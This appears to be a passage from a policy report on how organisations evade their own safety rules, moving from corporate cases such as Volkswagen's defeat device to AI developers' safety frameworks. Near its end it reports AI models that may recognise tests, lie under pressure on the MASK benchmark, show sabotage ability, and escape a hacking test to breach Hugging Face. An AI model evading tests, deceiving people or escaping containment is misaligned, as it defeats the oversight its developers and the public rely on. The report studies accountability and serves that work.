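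Mishina and his co-authors studied 194 manufacturers in the S&P 500 share index between 1990 and 1999. According to strategy+business' *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, they searched newspapers, regulatory filings and a newsletter on corporate crime, and found almost 500 incidents. The link between success and illegality was especially strong among prominent companies, meaning those on *Fortune* magazine's most-admired list. The researchers suggested that managers of a firm at its peak may take risks because they fear falling back, or because they have come to believe that the rules don't apply to them. The first explanation is close to Messner and Rosenfeld's argument that economic success has no end point.

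According to 3BL Media's *Quarterly Pressures Turn Good Execs Bad*, the study counted an incident when a firm was convicted or settled a case over an environmental violation, anti-competitive conduct, a false claim or fraud. A firm can settle without admitting anything, or break the law for years without being convicted or settling. Mishina said in The State News' *Professors research companies involved in illegal activity during '90s* (2009) that his team had expected successful companies to have the greatest opportunity to act illegally. Such companies also attract more attention from journalists and regulators. Admired firms may therefore have more recorded incidents partly because their violations are detected more often, and the study's count can't separate this from a higher rate of lawbreaking.

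### Policies that firms announced and did not carry out

Meyer and Rowan developed the idea of decoupling from close study of schools. Testing it on hundreds of firms is difficult because outsiders can read a policy but rarely see what staff do. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied share buyback programmes, in which a company's board authorises it to buy a stated number of its own shares from investors. Both that number and the number the company actually buys are public. Share prices usually rise on the announcement because it suggests that managers are confident and will return spare cash to shareholders. But the programme sets no date for the purchases, and managers can buy a fraction of the shares or none.

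The 412 firms in the study adopted 544 share buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year that a programme was open, firms bought an average of 9 per cent of the shares available under it. For programmes adopted earlier, total purchases averaged about 43 per cent of the shares available. Many of these announcements therefore led to real purchases, though well short of the stated amount.

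Firms carried out less of a programme when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac judged power by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Firms also carried out less of a programme when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left programmes unused, which suggests that executives learn from one another that an unused programme brings no trouble. The researchers corrected for the possibility that some kinds of firm were more likely to adopt a programme.

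These effects were small. With other factors held constant, a typical increase in the chief executive's power went with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in yearly purchases, compared with the average of 9. An unused programme may also have an innocent explanation. The programme only permits purchases, and a sensible manager might stop buying if the share price rose or the firm needed the cash.

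That reading is less plausible for chief executives' long-term incentive plans. Firms adopted these plans to tie pay to results, but in 54 per cent of cases they never granted any shares under them. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that unused plans were especially common in firms with powerful chief executives and in firms that had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans, and later ones may have adopted them mainly to look legitimate. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that shareholders could respond well to symbolic plans, which also helped to deter more substantial reforms. In terms of the four tests, the firms received credit for a procedure they had not carried out.

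The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is more closely related to safety. The American trade association for chemical makers started it in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Five years earlier, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy.

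*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the study covered 1,500 companies and allowed for each plant's size and type of product. Members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, which Responsible Care lacked. Georgia-Pacific, a member, still considered the programme effective, and a manager there told the Duke Chronicle that the company believed in its goals.

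The comparison is hard to interpret because firms chose whether to join. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from a respectable label, so the programme may have attracted firms that would have improved slowly anyway. Economists who later re-examined Responsible Care tried to remove this bias by predicting whether a firm would join from characteristics such as those of its other plants. They still found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme, which makes it less likely that the original result came only from the kind of firm that joined.

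Neither analysis observed whether plants followed the codes. Emissions might fall slowly because staff ignored the codes (policy-practice decoupling) or because the codes they followed did little to cut pollution (means-ends decoupling). The programme has since changed, partly because of this research, according to King's account in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. The findings therefore apply to the programme before it included outside certification.

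Someone usually has to visit an organisation to learn whether its staff follow a procedure. Olivier Boiral visited nine Canadian organisations for the case studies in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007). ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a firm's effects on the environment. A certified firm must have written procedures and targets, and an outside auditor periodically checks its system. Boiral found that certification was often ceremonial. The organisations had the documents the standard required, but these were only loosely connected to people's everyday work.

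Nine organisations are too few to show how common such a gap is, though they can show how it arises. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied a much larger sample of American plants in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) and found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Both results could be right, because an average improvement can include plants where certification changed nothing.

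### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from the 2009 model year and advertised them as "clean diesel". Before selling a model, it needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirming that the car met legal limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The manufacturer also had to disclose to the agency any device or software that made the emissions controls less effective in normal driving.

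In a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet stricter American emissions limits and still attract enough customers. Engineers instead used software that could recognise the official test. According to the EPA's September 2015 Notice of Violation, the software did this using inputs including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

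The laboratory readings were accurate, so repeating the official test more carefully would have produced the same low numbers. Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work, but not to investigate Volkswagen. In May 2014 the university reported that two Volkswagen models, a Jetta and a Passat, emitted far more on the road than the limit allowed.

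California's air regulator and the EPA asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. California tested the updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited improvement. The regulators then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In September 2015, more than a year after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted installing a "defeat device", the legal term for such software. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States. The company pleaded guilty in 2017.

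This case meets all four tests of evasion, although the government imposed the procedure on Volkswagen. The company advertised its cars as clean and used its certificates to sell them while hiding the software that made the certificates worthless. Unlike the engineers who worked on the shuttle's boosters before Challenger, the people responsible knew they were breaking a rule. They are also a good example of Merton's innovators, since they did not think they could reach their target in the approved way at an acceptable cost.

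### Why these studies give no base rate

A base rate would be the share of organisations with a safety procedure that are evading it at a given time. The manufacturers in Mishina's study had roughly one recorded incident per firm every four years, assuming all 194 stayed in the sample for the whole decade. That figure can't serve as a base rate because it leaves out violations that investigators missed or didn't pursue.

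Missed cases also distort comparisons. Suppose that 20 of every 100 firms break a rule in each of two industries. If investigators catch half the offenders in one industry and a tenth in the other, a researcher will record ten offenders per 100 firms in the first and two in the second. The first will look five times as bad, although the true rates are equal. Stricter inspection can also distort comparisons over time, because recorded violations may rise while the true number falls.

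Researchers can occasionally estimate how much wrongdoing goes undetected. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. This exposed more fraud among them than among other companies, and the estimate comes from the difference. It assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other firms to begin with. It also concerns securities fraud, where investors who lose money have a reason to look for wrongdoing. When a company skips a safety test and no accident follows, there may be no one with a similar reason to look.

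The studies of announced policies avoid part of this problem because Westphal and Zajac could count purchases at every firm with a programme, without waiting for someone to report a gap. But their figures apply only to buybacks and pay plans, in a period when investors were pressing American companies to adopt them. Responsible Care included only companies that had chosen to join. The Volkswagen case can't be used to estimate how many similar schemes remain undetected.

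Almost every study also measures something easier to record than the conduct it is about. Shares bought are used to measure whether firms honour commitments to shareholders, emissions to measure whether they follow a code, and a ticked box about a word game to measure honesty at work. A firm may do well on the substitute measure while neglecting the procedure, or the reverse. The figures of 54 per cent for unused pay plans and 30.2 per cent for paid students can't be soundly averaged into a rate of evasion for anyone else.

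### Which findings could apply to AI developers

The findings on buybacks and pay plans are the most likely to apply to AI developers, because their explanation depends on little that is specific to finance. Shareholders saw the announcement immediately and rewarded it before they could know whether the firm would follow through. Readers of an AI developer's safety framework are in a similar position but have less to check it against, because a company's share purchases appear in its accounts, while a skipped safety test may leave no public trace.

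If the finding about late adopters holds for AI developers, those that published a framework only after most of their competitors had should be less likely to carry it out. Researchers could test this. The finding about powerful chief executives has a parallel at OpenAI, where the chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. This is a weak reason to look closely at such arrangements, because the effect in the buyback study was so small.

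Near misses might matter too. A tester whose model scores just above a warning level, or whose safeguard falls just short of its target, is in a similar position to the student with eight words. The student had to report a false number, whereas someone judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk only has to interpret the evidence generously. But the students worked anonymously and alone, while several people normally see a developer's test results. The experiment is a reason to check borderline results for problems, but it doesn't show how often an outsider would find any.

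Responsible Care resembles the voluntary AI commitments in that an industry under public suspicion wrote its own code and attached no penalties to it. But King and Lenox could compare members with a large number of non-members, using emissions that the law required both to report. Nobody could run the same comparison on AI developers, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models, many of them signed the commitments at Seoul, and most of the harms their frameworks address have never happened. Mishina's results are even harder to apply. AI developers are prominent and have grown very fast, but it isn't clear how much of the pattern in his sample came from the firms' conduct and how much from the attention they received.

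Volkswagen's method has a more direct counterpart in AI. Engineers had to program the cars to recognise a test, but an AI model might learn to do so without anyone intending it, a possibility Robinson raised. The solution for the cars was to measure them in ordinary use, which the West Virginia researchers could do without Volkswagen's permission because anyone could get a Jetta. Outsiders do not have that kind of access to a model in internal deployment.

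## How far do AI developers keep the commitments they publish?

Anyone checking whether AI developers keep their promises has to rely mainly on what the companies publish. Some researchers have scored companies on each item in the wording of a promise, while others have asked experts to grade each company's safety work as a whole.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Eight more companies joined the original seven signatories of the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 items and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every item. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

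The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (equivalent to 25 of the 30 items). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent (four items). The top six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each scored at least 60 per cent. These six made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

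Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. This commitment covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored 0 on all three. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so the commitment did not suit them well.

The seventh commitment, on research into societal risks, shows how the researchers turned a promise into a score. Signatories agreed to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children and work to manage AI's risks proactively. The researchers made an item out of each of the first four. To score a company on protecting children, they went through these steps:

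1. They collected the company's own documents, such as blog posts, research papers, system cards and product policies.
2. They asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the item's wording, and read the pages it linked to.
3. They judged whether the documents were enough to show that the company took steps to protect children.
4. They gave the company a 1 if so, and a 0 if the documents were inadequate or they had found none.

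A company that scored 1 on two of the four items would get half marks for the commitment. The researchers made the criteria more specific when they found that scorers disagreed. They acknowledged that scoring each item 1 or 0 loses information, since a single adequate policy on child safety can score as much as a large programme. The promise to manage risks proactively, the closest of the five to what a safety framework does, had no item of its own.

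Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. This fits Westphal and Zajac's finding that late adopters were less likely to use the pay plans they had adopted, but there are simpler explanations. The early signatories had more time to act on the commitments, and they included the largest AI developers, which had more models to write about.

### Why silence scores the same as failure

Only the sixth commitment, to publish reports on significant new models, required companies to tell the public anything about their compliance. A company could carry out most of the others in full and never mention it. For the item on insider threats, four situations are possible:

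| Does the company run the programme? | Does it publish a convincing description? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 |

The company in the last row gets full marks even though it is evading its commitment by claiming credit for a programme it doesn't run. The company in the second row gets no marks, but it may have a good reason to keep quiet, because describing how it watches for disloyal staff would help those staff. The average of 17 per cent is therefore weak evidence about how well companies protect their weights, though it is much better evidence that the public can't find out.

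Wang and colleagues recognised that a company might comply without publishing proof. They defended scoring silence as failure on the grounds that the commitments were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This rule also gives companies a reason to publish, whereas leaving unanswered items out of the average would reward them for disclosing only what made them look good. Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They suggested that signatories to future commitments publish a report after six months on what they had done about each promise.

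Disclosure is only part of holding an organisation to account. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders must be able to observe what the organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify its conduct, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost judged that the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three for medical devices that use AI, since it reviews devices before sale, holds advisory committee proceedings in public and can order recalls. He described voluntary commitments by AI developers as the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compared. These are one analyst's ratings, and he offered the patterns in them as hypotheses. A scorecard helps outsiders observe what a company does, but the people who compile it cannot demand test records or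 penalise a company that won't produce them.

### Safety documents that arrived late or never

When a company has promised to publish something, its silence can be a real failure. Two releases in spring 2025 raised this problem.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short system card about three weeks after the release, before general availability in June. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with the release. Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

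OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. In May, OpenAI published a web page of safety test results, including those for GPT-4.1.

Both explanations depended on how the company classified its own model. The White House commitment covered significant public releases and made no exception for experimental ones, and people outside Google were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's position was stronger, because it released a more capable model, o3, with a system card the same week. But the 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful than any available when the companies signed, and GPT-4.1 met that threshold. OpenAI could still argue that the release was not "significant", a word the commitments did not define.

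OpenAI admitted that it had left out the document, which counts against calling this evasion. However, it gave its explanation to a reporter, so many of the model's users would not have seen it. Google's delay had a clearer effect on users, who had to take the company's word for its tests during those three weeks.

Both companies later published safety reports when they launched major models, OpenAI with GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google with Gemini 3 Pro that November. However, a report can be published on time and still disclose little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that leading developers were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm what they reported.

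The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the February 2025 summit in France to publish a safety framework. By then, four more companies had joined the original 16. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The other eight signatories had not published one. METR still counted 12 in December.

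The count of 12 generously includes xAI, which met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. xAI promised a revised version within three months but missed that date and published it in August 2025. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework when reviewers graded it for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the index urged Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full one. The grades were based on evidence up to June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

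A framework could be published on time and still lack the thresholds for intolerable risk that the Seoul text required. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

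### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six categories. The evidence came from public documents, research, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each category, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the results for four of the categories:

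| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D | Yes |
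| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- | No |

The other two categories are current harms, and governance and accountability. No company did well on "existential safety", which refers to a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

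Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. In the same edition, the institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because it had broadened its tests and worked with a range of outside testers. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

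The four companies that didn't answer the survey finished in the bottom four places. They may have had less to report, or they may have scored badly partly because they reported less. Z.ai did answer and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which suggests that answering doesn't prevent a low score when a company has little to report. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. A developer could have excellent safety procedures and still do poorly on either indicator.

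Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. In a statement to Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*), it said that releasing weights lets its customers adapt the models and build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a handful of developers decide in private what is safe for everyone else was risky, and that openly available models were a check on those developers' power.

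The objection has some merit, because one indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning (further training), and a developer has little control over this once anyone can download the model. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework and answer a survey. Z.ai also releases model weights, and it scored higher.

The Future of Life Institute also has a position to defend. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States in February 2026, and Axios noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. One reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the grades. A panel with other views might have given higher marks for existential safety, where reviewers have to judge plans for systems that do not yet exist.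 Reviewers' views matter less for simpler facts, such as whether a company has published a framework.

The Future of Life Institute wants the grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve, and more of them have begun to cooperate. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies initially showed little or no interest in the survey. Companies are also telling the public more about their tests. The July 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. By the December edition, xAI and Z.ai had disclosed more about how they assess risk, although the index's reviewers complained that companies still neglected important risks and that the companies' external reviewers were not truly independent.

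A company's grade may therefore rise in a later edition because it has improved its tests, or only because it has described them more fully. The institute says its risk assessment category focuses on tests that companies have carried out. But reviewers generally learn about those tests from the companies themselves, and a system card could look complete even if a tester had cut an evaluation short.

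### Safeguards on models inside the company

Developers disclose least about models they deploy only internally, because no customer uses these models and the developer may not have announced that they exist. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

The AI policy researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning have said that developers often leave such models without adequate protection. *'We can't trust them completely'*, a Fortune report (Gioino, 2026), quotes them as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning had written a paper with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may know more than most outsiders about what happens there. Still, their statement is a judgement, and it does not show how many models lack safeguards or which ones.

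Lacking an internal safeguard counts as evasion only if the developer has promised to have one. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, one company reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. That company could leave its internal models unprotected without breaking its own rules. Another reported formal requirements that covered risks such as hacking and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but were less strict than those for public releases.

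OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for Critical models and that it had no models at that level. The requirement therefore had little practical effect until the Astra assessment a year later.

The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, employees start using a model widely. OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal deployment. Checking whether staff carry it out would require access to the test records and the dates employees gained access to the model.

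## How can a developer depart from a rule that is still in force?

A developer can avoid following one of its own safety rules without changing the text. It can read the rule narrowly, rely on tests of an earlier model, treat a product as exempt, or delay a finding that would make the rule apply. It can also withhold resources it promised for safety work. Critics have accused AI developers of each of these.

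The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, made many of the accusations. Gallagher presented several of them for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and argued that developers should not write the standards they have to meet. Because the group is arguing for a position, its account needs checking against what the companies published.

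### Reading a rule narrowly: GPT-5.3-Codex

The disputed rule is one line in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For each dangerous ability, the table sets out what a model can do, what harm could follow and what OpenAI must do about it. These are the relevant parts of the entry for a High rating in cybersecurity:

| Column | Content | Mentions long-range autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | No |
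| Associated risk | Attacks could multiply. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could also get round OpenAI's own monitoring and containment | Yes |
| Safeguards | Among others, safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | No |

Safeguards against misalignment protect people from a model that might deceive staff, hide its abilities or sabotage their work. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

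On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that had passed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it gave the model that rating as a precaution. This was the first time it had given a model that rating at launch. The card's introduction describes this step as "activating the associated safeguards".

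Most of the safeguards in the card concern misuse by customers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required people who often used the model's riskier abilities to verify their identity. Section 5.2.1.5 covers the danger from the model itself. OpenAI had monitored its employees' use of such models for five months, but it checked their activity afterwards instead of stopping it as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

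Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the group also accused the company of breaking SB 53, a California law in effect since January 2026. The law requires major AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Violations can lead to fines. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

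OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous. Readers could think that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards, whereas OpenAI meant them to apply only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure something related to the ability in question, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgement.

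The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. A separate table lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy in a model that already has a High rating, so the drafters may well have had that combination in mind. It is also reasonable to interpret a safeguard in light of the risk listed beside it. If a model can't act alone for long enough to defeat OpenAI's controls, a safeguard against that would prevent little.

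But the requirement as printed contains no such condition. In April 2025, long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The framework also gives examples of claims OpenAI might use to argue that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its argument about autonomy in a safeguards report, with evidence, instead of using it to argue that no report was needed. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. The framework isn't a contract, but the same approach would favour the accusers.

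Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company had limited evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy in question. It wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. It treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

Other results in the card are mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on hard tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that covert deceptive behaviour was rare but that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models. It noted that such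 gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

OpenAI probably broke its rule as written. Whether it evaded the rule is less clear, because it disclosed both its interpretation and the weakness of its monitoring in the document where readers would look for them. Still, someone who read only the introduction would have believed that all the associated safeguards were active. OpenAI could also have clarified the wording before the release, as the Midas Project argued, so that people could object to its interpretation first.

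### Relying on an older evaluation: Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google DeepMind published version 3.0 in September 2025, and it was in force until April 2026. The rule is needed because a developer can correctly find that a model is too weak to be dangerous, then improve it until the finding no longer holds.

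Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro that improves its performance on complex problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports results in mathematics, coding, physics, chemistry and other subjects, but includes no tests for dangerous capabilities.

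The Midas Project accused Google of relying on safety evaluations of a weaker model. Gallagher also suspected that the update ran on an unannounced new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card, a week later. If she is right, customers used a frontier model for a week while Google referred people to tests of the previous model.

A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

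Google's explanation would have been stronger if the update had made little difference to performance. The rule as quoted depends on what an update can do, so it could apply even if Google had not changed the underlying model. If the earlier version of Deep Think already did better than ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, the two ARC-AGI-2 scores overstate the effect of the update. Performance on abstract puzzles is also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But the rule does not require an increase in dangerous abilities before Google tests again, since the tests are meant to find such an increase.

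By comparison, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reused Gemini 3 Pro's results because Flash was less capable. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical capability levels, so a weaker model was unlikely to reach one. The same reasoning doesn't work for a stronger model, which could reach a level that the earlier model did not.

Google's second answer matters more than its first. If staff ran suitable new evaluations before the launch, they carried out the step in substance and failed only to show outsiders the results. If the additional tests covered only ordinary problems such as offensive replies, Google was still relying on the older evaluation for a purpose it could not serve. Google's description of the tests, as Gallagher reports it, is too brief to show which happened. The Midas Project therefore has a good argument that the rule applied, but much weaker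 evidence that Google failed to follow it.

### Exempting a product: Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's rule contained a number. According to Gallagher, the safety framework that the company published in August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to make statements they have reason to believe are false. A limit of this kind leaves little room for generous interpretation.

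A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which had scored 71.9 per cent on MASK. The Midas Project accused the company of ignoring its own rule. xAI replied that the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

Treating coding models differently has some merit. A test in which a model answers questions under pressure may poorly predict how it behaves when a programmer asks it to fix an error. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts on a user's behalf than when it only talks. Honesty matters for coding too, since a programmer may install faulty software if the model falsely reports that the software passed its tests.

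The timing of the exemption matters more than its merits. If xAI's framework already excluded coding models, the company followed a rule that covered less than readers might have expected. If xAI created the exemption after it saw the score, the limit had no effect in the first week that it mattered. Gallagher describes the limit as covering any model, which would make this the clearest breach of the five, but she is describing the text as the company's accuser.

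xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also says it falls just below the threshold, and the threshold concerns lying. The figure therefore almost certainly measures dishonesty, meaning that the model lied in 49 per cent of cases and passed by one percentage point. If it really measured honesty, it would not show that the model had passed at all.

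A result so close to the limit deserves a second look, for the same reason as the students who had made eight words and needed nine. The score could equally mean that xAI repeated the test until the model passed, trained the model on material that resembled the test, or worked to make the model more honest and stopped once it met the target. It also shows how little the rule requires, because a company can obey it while releasing a model that lies almost half the time when tested. This is means-ends decoupling, and stricter compliance would not fix it.

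### Not declaring a threshold crossed: the Hugging Face breach

The strictest instruction in OpenAI's framework covers models rated Critical, which in cybersecurity roughly means models that can break into well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This applies only once OpenAI decides that a model has reached that level.

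A company has a strong incentive not to find that its model has the abilities that would trigger a safety rule. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said that such rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, according to Gallagher. He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

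In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that a highly capable research model, available only inside the company, was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, also took part.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached Critical. Calvin said the research model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and used previously unknown flaws. He added that the definition was vague, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the breach might not have involved the most severe kind.

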